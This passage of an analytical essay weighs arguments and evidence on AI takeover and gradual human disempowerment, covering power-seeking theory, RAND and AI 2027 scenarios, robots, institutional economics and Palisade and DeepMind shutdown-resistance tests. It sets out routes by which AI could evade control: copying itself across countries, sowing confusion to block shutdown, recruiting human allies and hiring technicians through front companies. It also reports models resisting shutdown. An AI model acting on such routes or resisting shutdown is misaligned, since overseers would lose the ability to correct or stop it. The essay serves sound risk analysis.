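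A more basic doubt is whether a system trained on scores would come to pursue them at all. Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward strengthens whatever was happening inside the system when it did well, which need not include any representation of reward. A dog trained with biscuits may end up coming to anybody who whistles, even when there is no biscuit. Similarly, an agent rewarded for fixing software might simply develop a habit of fixing software. Christiano's argument requires many of these systems to represent the score, or something close to it, as a goal and to pursue it beyond the current task. An agent that pursued only its score on the current task could let people switch it off afterwards, unless it expected them to check the logs later and cancel the points.

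Experiments can test whether real systems behave like this, so this version is easier to test than Omohundro's, but it doesn't yield a precise probability. In September 2026 Christiano put the risk at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview two months later, he said the risk over the next year was nearer to 10 per cent than to 1. He describes such figures as his subjective beliefs, and they don't come from a model.

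### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the argument confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate that only certain animals have. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence does not produce this drive "any more than horns do". In their view, humans want status because they descend from social primates who competed for it, and nobody has to build that urge into a machine. LeCun often points out that orangutans are also clever, but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another.

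The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends come from somewhere else, which for a machine means its designers. He also finds the paperclip story incoherent, because a system clever enough to outwit humanity would surely understand that its owners did not want to become paperclips.

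Hinton agrees with the first part but draws the opposite conclusion. Field (2026) quotes him in *'Sock puppets'* as saying the central difficulty is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. If intelligence doesn't bring goals with it, it doesn't bring good goals either. As for the paperclips, Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* also discusses how such a smart system could have such silly aims. The usual answer is that understanding what somebody wants is different from wanting it too. For example, people understand why evolution gave them a sex drive, but they still use contraception.

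LeCun's point about primates is right, and it undermines the plots of many films, but it doesn't address the case of the broom, which blocks the off switch so that it can fill a cauldron. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to LeCun in an online debate in 2019. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

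LeCun replied that one would have to be extraordinarily stupid to build a powerful machine with an objective like that and no safeguards. He argued that engineers would add terms to the objective that forbid harming people, and would add more whenever they saw something they hadn't foreseen. This is a much better argument than the one about orangutans, but it assumes that engineers can write the objective down. LeCun has long wanted developers to replace language models with a design that would let them do this and build in the limits. The agents that companies now sell have no place to write a limit that the system must obey. Developers can reward an agent for respecting a limit, but then have to test whether it does.

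## Whether machines could win power and keep it

An agent that ignored its limits would still have to beat the people who wanted to stop it. Nobody can test who would win by experiment, so most of the evidence comes from scenarios. A good scenario lays out the conditions a takeover would require, which readers can check separately, but it can't show that a takeover will happen.

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, defended this approach in 2023, telling Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that if a takeover is at all likely, it shouldn't be hard to describe some of the ways it could happen. According to Shulman, Yudkowsky thinks any plan people describe will be worse than the one a superintelligent system would find. That may be true. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing how. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI system would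 start without land, soldiers or hands, so it matters whether anyone can explain how it would get them.

### What a takeover would need

To turn its rebellion into a takeover, the agent that locked the engineers out of the electricity grid would also need computers that people could not switch off. It would need money or willing helpers, because somebody still has to sign leases and carry boxes. It would need some means of coercion when the police or the army arrived. To stay in power for years, it would need power stations, chip factories and repair crews that kept working even if people no longer wanted them to. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power applies here, because a highly capable system with none of these things could do very little.

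The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, concluded in early 2026 that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that finding and lists what AI would have to do much better to cause one, including planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The finding predates the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents did some of these things on a small scale. The list also covers only skills, and a system that had all of them could still run out of working chips.

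### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, examined human extinction, a more extreme outcome than takeover. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively wipe out humanity. They used published research and RAND's own specialists to assess whether nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate could each kill everyone, and what an AI system would have to do to bring that about. The work was closer to desk research than to the simulations described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

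People are hard to exterminate because there are so many of them and they live almost everywhere. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some would probably survive even if every nuclear weapon went off. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that pandemics worried the researchers more, but even a very deadly disease would leave scattered survivors, and something would then have to find them.

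The researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to aim at it, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. They judged this extremely difficult but could not rule it out, and they gave no probability. They also expected that most routes to extinction would take long enough for people to notice and respond.

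This is good evidence against the idea that a clever program could quickly kill everyone. It is weaker evidence against takeover, because machines could take power without aiming to kill anyone or hunting down the last survivors. People can survive without having power, as do some communities in the Amazon that avoid all contact with outsiders and have no say in how Brazil is governed. The condition that machines aim at extinction also leaves out the possibility that many people die as a side effect of something else the machines do. But the last condition, that the machines can survive without human maintenance, applies to takeover too, unless people keep doing the maintenance.

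### How Christiano thinks machines could win

Christiano argued in his second Hinton lecture that AI systems might soon succeed if they tried to overpower human institutions. According to BetaKit, he said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Their numbers matter as much as their skill. A country needs about twenty years to raise and train a soldier, but a company with one capable AI system can run as many copies as its computers can support.

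Besides hacking, designing weapons and commandeering robots, these systems could get people to do things the systems could not do themselves. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the expert as saying that a system could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals off against one another. Shulman had similarly argued that some countries might cooperate with AI systems in return for technology. He also warned developers against relying on AI systems to police each other, since this would fail if they all tried to take over at the same time.

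Christiano told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means systems much better than humans at almost everything. He puts the chance of a takeover in the same year closer to 10 per cent, so he evidently thinks people would often slow down in time or keep control for a while.

Part of the OpenAI board member's evidence is a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which uses jobs that took freelance workers about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports him as saying that the share of these jobs AI systems do acceptably rose from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year. He also points to Anthropic, where the pace of AI progress seems to have roughly doubled within a year. METR, a non-profit that measures what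 AI systems can do, sent researchers to check the company's private data and reached a similar conclusion, but outsiders can't examine all of that data.

These results are striking, but a freelance client wants the work to succeed, whereas a government would try to stop a takeover. AI systems have also improved fastest in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check the answer and the system can try a problem a million times. They can't practise a coup against a real government in that way. Christiano responds that superintelligent systems would learn quickly from a little real-world experience, so even one trained entirely inside a data centre could outmatch people. Much of his case depends on skills carrying over like this, which nobody has measured.

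Christiano thinks that humanity might struggle to recover from an incident like the one in July if it involved a much stronger model, which he calls GPT-10. A company that ran on such agents might be unable to afford to rebuild everything they had touched. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this plausible but sees it as another point of disagreement, because he suspects that many people don't believe an incident could escalate in that way.

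### Why people might not switch it off

Somebody can cut the power to any data centre. But running a finished model takes far fewer computers than training it did, so a system that had copied itself might be in many buildings, some of them in countries that would not cooperate. People would have to find the copies and then agree to shut them all down.

Christiano expects the agreement to be the harder part. If a government took drastic action against an AI system, the system could spread confusion. People might not know whether the AI was out of control, or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it. Their doubt would be reasonable, because a politician planning to rule through machines might also declare an AI emergency and take over the data centres. The public would need a trustworthy way to tell a real emergency from a power grab.

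A company or country that shut down its AI systems would also be at a disadvantage against rivals that kept theirs. Christiano especially fears that the United States will decide further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the technology. He therefore wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms until they can keep their models from being stolen. "I think they should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

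But frightened governments do sometimes accept severe disruption. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for five days during mass protests. In 2020 governments closed much of the world economy within weeks. In both cases officials could see what they were afraid of. An AI system that showed no sign of being a threat until it was hard to remove would give them much less reason to act.

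### The machines' need for people

Even a system that survived all this would need spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors in 2024, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, but somebody still has to replace a burned-out processor. The replacement probably comes from TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees. TSMC prints its most advanced chips with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to make, and ASML has about 5,000 suppliers.

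This is a serious constraint on a takeover. An AI system that killed or drove away these people would stop working once its chips wore out, and probably much sooner, because power stations need attention every day. Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people well for much the same reason. A system that planned ahead would have reason to wait, and people could use that time to discover what it was planning.

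But rulers have always depended on the people they rule. The British East India Company governed much of India with an army in which Indian soldiers outnumbered Europeans by about five to one. The Company paid them regularly, and a soldier who refused orders on his own would only have ruined himself. British rule nearly collapsed when a large part of the army rebelled together in 1857, but by then the Company had depended on Indian soldiers for a century. An AI system that paid its technicians through an ordinary-looking company might not have to frighten them, because they wouldn't know they were working for an AI.

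Machines depend on people to keep them running, which is a good reason not to expect a sudden extermination. That dependence offers less protection against a system that keeps people alive and at work, because a strike against it would hurt the strikers too. Data centres often keep only a day or two of fuel for their generators, so cutting off the grid could soon shut them down, but the same grid also runs hospitals and water pumps.

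### The robots that exist

A system that didn't want to rely on people would need robots, and there are already millions. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat one movement, such as welding the same seam, until a technician sets them up for another. A system that seized them all could not use them as an army.

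Drones would be more useful for coercion. Ukraine alone made about two million in 2024, which shows how fast a country can build them when it has to. But people assembled those drones, charged their batteries and carried them to the front.

Humanoid robots, the kind that might replace people in jobs designed for people, are still rare. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments in 2025. The American company Figure ran its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina for about eleven months and says they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. The forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. Elon Musk had hoped to build thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots in 2025, but in January 2026 he conceded that they were not yet doing significant work in the company's factories.

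Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation of work only around 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that by 2027 AI systems would be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be quick progress, but it also suggests that robots can't do this yet.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks skilled robot hands will take much longer to develop. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) objects that companies are trying to teach robots with videos of people at work, which contain no information about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person lights a match in a few seconds, then takes about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, although she can still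 see the match. Speech recognition succeeded because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound, and nobody has done the same for touch. In January 2026, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036.

Brooks has built robots for forty years, and his argument about touch is convincing as an account of today's methods, but less so as a forecast of what much better AI researchers, human or artificial, could do with other methods. A takeover also wouldn't require robots dexterous enough to light a match. Engineers can redesign a factory so that every part arrives in the same position and a machine with a crude gripper can do the job. Repairs are harder to simplify this way because faults occur in different places.

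### How fast robots could multiply

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) how AI might get round the shortage of robots. AI systems would first direct human workers, so that an untrained person with a headset could do a technician's job. Robots would then replace those workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots might double in about a year at first, and faster later.

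*AI 2027* projects a much quicker start, with factories producing about a million robots a month roughly a year after superintelligent systems begin to convert them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. It compares the conversion to American car makers' switch to weapons in the Second World War. Ford began building its bomber factory at Willow Run in 1941, and by 1944 the factory was producing about one bomber an hour.

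A million a month is about 900 times the rate at which humanoids shipped in 2025. If output only doubled every year, it would take nearly ten years to get there, so the scenario depends on converting existing factories. There is enough material for that, since twelve million robots of 70 kilograms each weigh about as much as 560,000 cars, and the world makes some 90 million vehicles a year. The difficulty is the motors, gears and hands, which car factories don't make in anything like the right form. In April 2025, for example, Tesla's Optimus was held up by Chinese export controls on the magnets in its motors.

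Even a million robots a month would be slow compared with the size of the human workforce, which is more than 3.5 billion. At that rate, building a billion robots would take over eighty years. If output started at that level and doubled every year, it would take less than seven. A system that needed only to maintain its own supply of chips and electricity would require far fewer robots, but nobody has worked out convincingly how many, because its suppliers depend on other suppliers, who also need food, roads and spare parts.

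The AI Futures Project later expected events to unfold more slowly than in its scenario, but Shapira notes in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* that it has since returned its forecast for an intelligence explosion to 2027. That forecast is about software and doesn't show that the factories would be ready.

In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the machines don't have to capture factories, because the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of falling behind, set aside special economic zones where AI systems can build robots with few restrictions. The AI systems are helpful and popular, and they kill people only in 2030, to take the rest of the land once the robot economy has filled the zones. The governments can see the factories, which would be visible from space, but they think the robots are on their side.

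## The argument that people could lose control gradually

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, governments willingly give machines land and factories, and the machines later turn on them. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control even if machines never turned on them. They might keep handing over work and decisions, with a good reason each time, until they had too little influence left to take anything back.

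### How institutions could stop serving people

Companies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people can force them to, by voting, suing or shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues add that these institutions also need people. A company needs staff and customers, a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers who broadly consent to its rule, and even a religion needs people to pass it on. A government that starves its workers weakens itself, so it has a reason to feed them whether or not it holds elections.

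Capable machines would remove much of the need for people. If software and robots do a job better and more cheaply, employers stop paying people to do it. People then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. AI systems would write a growing share of what people read, and might eventually write mostly for one another. At present, a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear, but software could keep spreading it. A government could use software instead of people to draft its rules and guard its buildings.

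People could still decide to keep humans in charge, but they would lose out to competitors that automated. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary company that makes hammers. A technology firm starts selling robots that make hammers far faster than the company's staff can, and AI agents for the business side. Suppose the company has one rival, and each earns 10 million dollars a year with people in charge. If only one automates, it earns 14 million and the other earns 4 million. If both automate, they cut prices until each earns 8 million. Each company earns more by automating whatever the other does, so both automate and both end up poorer. A law requiring human managers would leave both owners better off, though their customers would pay more for hammers. But foreign hammer makers wouldn't have to obey it, and governments face much the same choice about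 automating their armies.

Finally, when people lose control in one part of society, it becomes harder to keep control in others. Voters normally use the state to restrain companies, and journalists use publicity to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying, while people who get their news and companionship from AI systems see less reason to restrict those systems. A government that relies on the companies for revenue then hesitates to regulate them, so they grow further.

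The argument depends on machines becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. If people are still needed for much of it, they keep some bargaining power, and the later steps are much less likely.

### A treasury that no longer needs workers

In an invented country, the government collects 100 billion crowns a year. About 70 billion comes from taxes on wages and on what workers buy, and 30 billion from taxes on company profits. Twenty years later, AI has made the country much richer, and the government collects 200 billion. Only 20 billion of that comes from workers, and the other 180 billion comes in equal parts from twelve AI companies.

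At the start, a month-long general strike would have cost the treasury nearly 6 billion crowns in workers' taxes, and more once the factories stopped. Twenty years later, the same strike would cost it less than 2 billion, even though total revenue has doubled. The treasury would lose 15 billion a year if one AI company moved abroad, so even an honest finance minister has reason to answer that company's calls first. She also notices that the extra taxes from better-paid graduates no longer cover the cost of schools, while a new power station for data centres pays for itself.

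If the government pays everyone a generous income, people are disempowered only in the relative sense that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They are richer than their parents but have little say in what the economy is for. Disempowerment becomes absolute if demand from data centres raises the price of land and electricity until the income no longer covers rent and food, and people cannot get it raised. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme version to "cattle in an industrial farm".

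Some real governments already live on oil money rather than taxes on their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that oil wealth tended to make them less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had no such effect. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. But most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, and the state still needed nurses and soldiers. No oil state has gone as far as the invented one, because oil can't replace workers.

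Even in the invented country, people might win back their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes two quantities. The first, which we can call *H*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far people can, at a given time, shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The second, *Q*, is the estimated probability, under stated conditions, that people keep or regain such influence. The probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. An occupied country whose allies are about to liberate it might have a low *H* but a high *Q*, while the country with the twelve companies might still have a middling *H* even as its *Q* falls every year. The distinction matters because dependence on machines is a catastrophe in this sense only if people can't get out of it, though nobody knows how to measure either quantity precisely.

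### Two other slow catastrophes

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a slow loss of control, which he thought more realistic than the usual picture of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part of his account, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. A police force that used AI to lower that number might discourage victims from reporting, and the public would see only the good statistics. If the same thing happened in companies, newspapers and ministries, people would base decisions on numbers that had less and less to do with their lives.

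The second part describes how training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, which can cause sudden breakdowns. Christiano called the first ending "going out with a whimper" and the second, which is close to the takeover he now warns of, "going out with a bang."

Christiano's "whimper" has a different cause from the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. His police force fails because it measures the wrong thing, which could happen even if it still employed thousands of officers. The hypothetical treasury could measure its citizens' welfare perfectly and still have little reason to act on the results. Better statistics would help with the police force's problem but much less with the treasury's.

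The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* AI risks, in which one abrupt event causes a catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. As Jedlička summarises her scenario, the harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms might combine. For example, a town that can normally cope with a flood would cope less well if fake warnings had taught residents to ignore alarms, the council had laid off the people who understood the drains, and hackers had just shut down the pumps.

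Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe may flourish without people. Worsening breakdowns would therefore support her account, but a long boom in which people made fewer and fewer of the decisions would look like success to anyone watching only for breakdowns. Some of the harms she describes, such as surveillance, may also be cases of people ruling through machines, since someone has to order the surveillance.

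### Counting who decides

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) tried to make this kind of loss measurable. They drew on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of participants who get their way if they all agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any member would make it no longer decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems belong to them.

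In a hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority vote, three members are enough to carry a decision, and there are ten possible groups of three. AI systems could replace the members one at a time.

| AI members out of five | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

After the first replacement, humans still hold four of the five seats, but only four of the ten possible three-member majorities are still all human. After the third, the AI members can decide alone and the humans cannot. Most of the loss in all-human majorities comes with the first replacement, even though humans lose only one seat each time.

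Moon and Boudreaux call this mechanism AI enfranchisement. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of decisions. The third is agenda control, in which AI systems choose the options people get to see. If software reduces forty proposals to three before the committee meets, all five members can be human and the table will show nothing wrong. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle mechanism in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people never learn about the options the software left out.

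The main formal result is that the process has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. But a human dictator is also a single minimal coalition, and so are the twelve members of a jury that must be unanimous. An auditor therefore can't tell from the number of coalitions alone whether machines have replaced people, and also has to look at who belongs to them.

The model works best for decisions with known participants and a known voting rule. It is harder to identify which coalition sets the price of tin or decides what people find funny, though Moon and Boudreaux think their measures apply to a wide variety of decisions. The measures can be used to track a loss of control, but they don't predict when it will happen.

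Boudreaux expects the loss of control to last because AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from thousands of institutions would be complicated and expensive. MIT describes an economic model of how people could lose those skills. In the model, people who get good answers from AI put less effort into learning, and the knowledge everyone shares declines because it depends on that learning. Modestly accurate AI leaves people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better answers. The model also has a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge, so the damage need not be gradual.

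Moon and Boudreaux recommend that institutions regularly test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide high-stakes matters. RAND is developing "agency audits" for new AI models. These audits could measure, for example, how often people override a recommendation and how much time they have to think about it.

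### Jedlička's criticism

Jedlička's main criticism is that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only positive feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. This leaves out negative feedback, in which a change sets off something that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because a room is getting warmer. Jedlička considers such accounts a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through.

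Whether people give up control depends on what they believe. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widely believed forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps long before any such system exists. A forecast of gradual disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

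Jedlička finds it especially implausible that people would stay passive. He points to hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of machinery. Psychologists also find that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to restore it. Jedlička expects AI to have defenders too, including people whose jobs depend on it and people who have grown attached to it. He cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" as rival political blocs, and thinks conflict between them could turn violent.

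Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both AI companies and what the public hears about them. Disempowerment that is "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, would have to happen despite all of these governments. Jedlička thinks it more likely that some countries would restrict AI while others developed it quickly, and that wars or revolutions would change the course of both groups.

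This is a good objection to the idea that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness, since almost no other large change in history has been smooth. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion that people could lose control, because they could resist and fail. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anyone rebelled. He suggests in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI system might foresee unrest and steer it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. Jedlička thinks they pass over this too quickly.

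### Why resistance might fail

The writers' strike shows that resistance can work when the people in power need those who are resisting. After 148 days, the writers won an agreement that studios could not make them use AI, because the studios needed their scripts. If software had been writing scripts that audiences liked just as much, the studios would have saved money during the strike. The stockingers who broke frames also had leverage because their employers needed their work. Similarly, a government has to worry about protesters if its soldiers might refuse to fire on them. Davidson and colleagues' work on AI-enabled coups deals with what happens when a government no longer has that worry.

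People have most of their leverage now, while they have lost little and have less reason to use it. A military coup happens on a particular day, so people know when to protest. The finance minister in the invented country never does anything that would prompt a protest, and by the time people are angry enough to strike, a strike may no longer put much pressure on her.

Differences between countries offer some protection, but perhaps only as long as stronger countries tolerate them. Japan's rulers kept out most foreigners for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced them to open ports. A country that kept people in charge of its economy and army might likewise live as it wished until a neighbour with a machine-run economy wanted something from it. It might persuade its neighbours to adopt the same limits, as countries have done with some weapons, but only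 before the gap in power became too wide.

### Could people keep control without working?

Many economists would object that people don't need to work to have power. Pensioners in rich countries mostly don't work, yet they own houses and shares, vote in large numbers and benefit considerably from government spending. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares on behalf of the whole population, and a country could hold shares in AI companies in the same way. If citizens owned these companies, they would receive the profits and could dismiss the managers.

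The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument about law in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. In his view, it matters more for robots to share a legal system with people than to share their values. He reasoned, roughly, that machines would need property and contracts to deal with one another, and that robbing humans would put those arrangements at risk.

History only partly supports this, because a legal system can take things from one group and still work well for everyone else. Between 1750 and 1850, the British Parliament passed thousands of acts that enclosed open fields and common land. Many villagers lost the right to graze a cow or gather fuel, but the landowners' own property was no less secure afterwards.

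The comparison with pensioners has a similar weakness. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, a reason AI systems don't have. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century largely to prevent revolution. If so, the right to vote outlasted the threat that won it, since people kept it through long periods when revolution was unlikely. No one knows whether it could also outlast the state's need for soldiers and taxpayers, because no modern state has stopped needing them.

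Ownership and law also require people to understand what they are approving. American states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for government AI, including impact assessments and human review. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a person in the process may not be exercising any judgement. In his research, people came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported their own reasoning. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. A shareholder voting on a plan that only software can evaluate is in much the same position.

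Another objection is that labour may keep its leverage for much longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear. The blog essay *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay* quotes a Stanford study's forecast that automation will speed up the economy remarkably slowly because of "weak links", the tasks that machines still can't do. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a day. If machines do nine of them instantly, the job still takes a day and still needs the person who does the tenth. That person can ask for a lot of money, unless everyone who used to do the other nine steps now competes for the same work. The essay does raise concerns about what happens to people in the meantime. At AES, an American power company, AI agents cut an audit from fourteen days to one hour, which leaves an auditor very little time to disagree with the agents.

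Slow automation would give voters time to spread ownership and write protections into law while they still had leverage. Economists who expect people to keep control are therefore relying on politics, as Jedlička does, and on politicians acting before they have to.

### Gradual disempowerment and takeover

The argument for gradual loss of control does not assume that any machine wants power. In the hammer example, an AI adviser that served only its owner's interests would still correctly recommend automating.

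Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) identify seven ways AI could cause social and political institutions to fail, and treat them as distinct from faults in individual models. Suppose a ministry invites comments on a new rule, and ten thousand companies each ask an AI system to write a careful, truthful objection. Every system does what its user wants and stays within the law. The ministry's officials can't read all the objections, so they buy software to do it. Software is then both writing and reading the comments on a rule that people will have to live under.

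A good objection is that truly aligned systems would help people avoid such traps. If everyone had an adviser much wiser than any human, the advisers could warn of what was coming and negotiate agreements among rival companies or states. This might well work, but "aligned" would have to mean more than "obedient", because an adviser that simply follows a company's orders will help the company escape the agreement. It would also matter who had the best advisers. Alignment is probably necessary for a good outcome with very capable machines, but Kulveit and colleagues have a reasonable case that it isn't sufficient.

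A gradual loss of control could also make a takeover easier. One of the main obstacles to a takeover is that AI systems need human technicians and suppliers, and a society that had automated those jobs for ordinary commercial reasons would have removed that obstacle. AI systems would already hold the passwords and run the repairs, and few people would remember how to do without them. Christiano made this connection in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. He said that once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the system could stop them from reversing the decision. By then, AI systems that did not want to go back would be doing almost everything in the world.

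## Experiments on whether AI systems resist their operators

Researchers can give an AI agent a job, tell it to stop and see whether it does, though they can't stage a society in which AI systems do almost all the work. The theory that machines would seek power predicts that a capable agent will sometimes refuse to stop, because it can't finish its job if it is switched off. Researchers run each test many times because a language model's output is partly random, so the agent may act differently under the same instructions.

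If an agent blocks its own shutdown in 30 out of 100 test runs, the test shows that the model can behave this way under those conditions. It doesn't show that 30 per cent of agents in everyday use would do so, just as a crash test at 50 kilometres an hour shows what happens to a car but not how often drivers hit walls. The figure also doesn't explain the behaviour. To find a cause, researchers have to change only one condition and compare the results.

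### Switching a model off during a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would switch it off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. It ran more than 100,000 trials.

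*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews the results of Palisade's shutdown experiments. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

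Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the test around the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure, under which the model failed if it did anything except run the command that would switch it off, even if it only looked quickly through the files. Each version of the test had 1,000 runs.

| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
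|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and we will wipe you and install a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after you hand in your answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clearer instructions every time, in 500 runs each. The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to finish the maths, which the same user had told them to do, and did not know which instruction mattered more. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it had mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress in the reasoning it wrote before acting.

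The last two rows are hard to explain with a survival instinct. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted more when the team threatened to wipe it, and had as much reason to resist after handing in its answers as before. But ambiguity is a weak explanation for the second row. Most people would understand an instruction to comply with a shutdown message, and Gemini still did something else 16 per cent of the time.

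Thorstad adds that Palisade's test used a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Blackmail in an invented company

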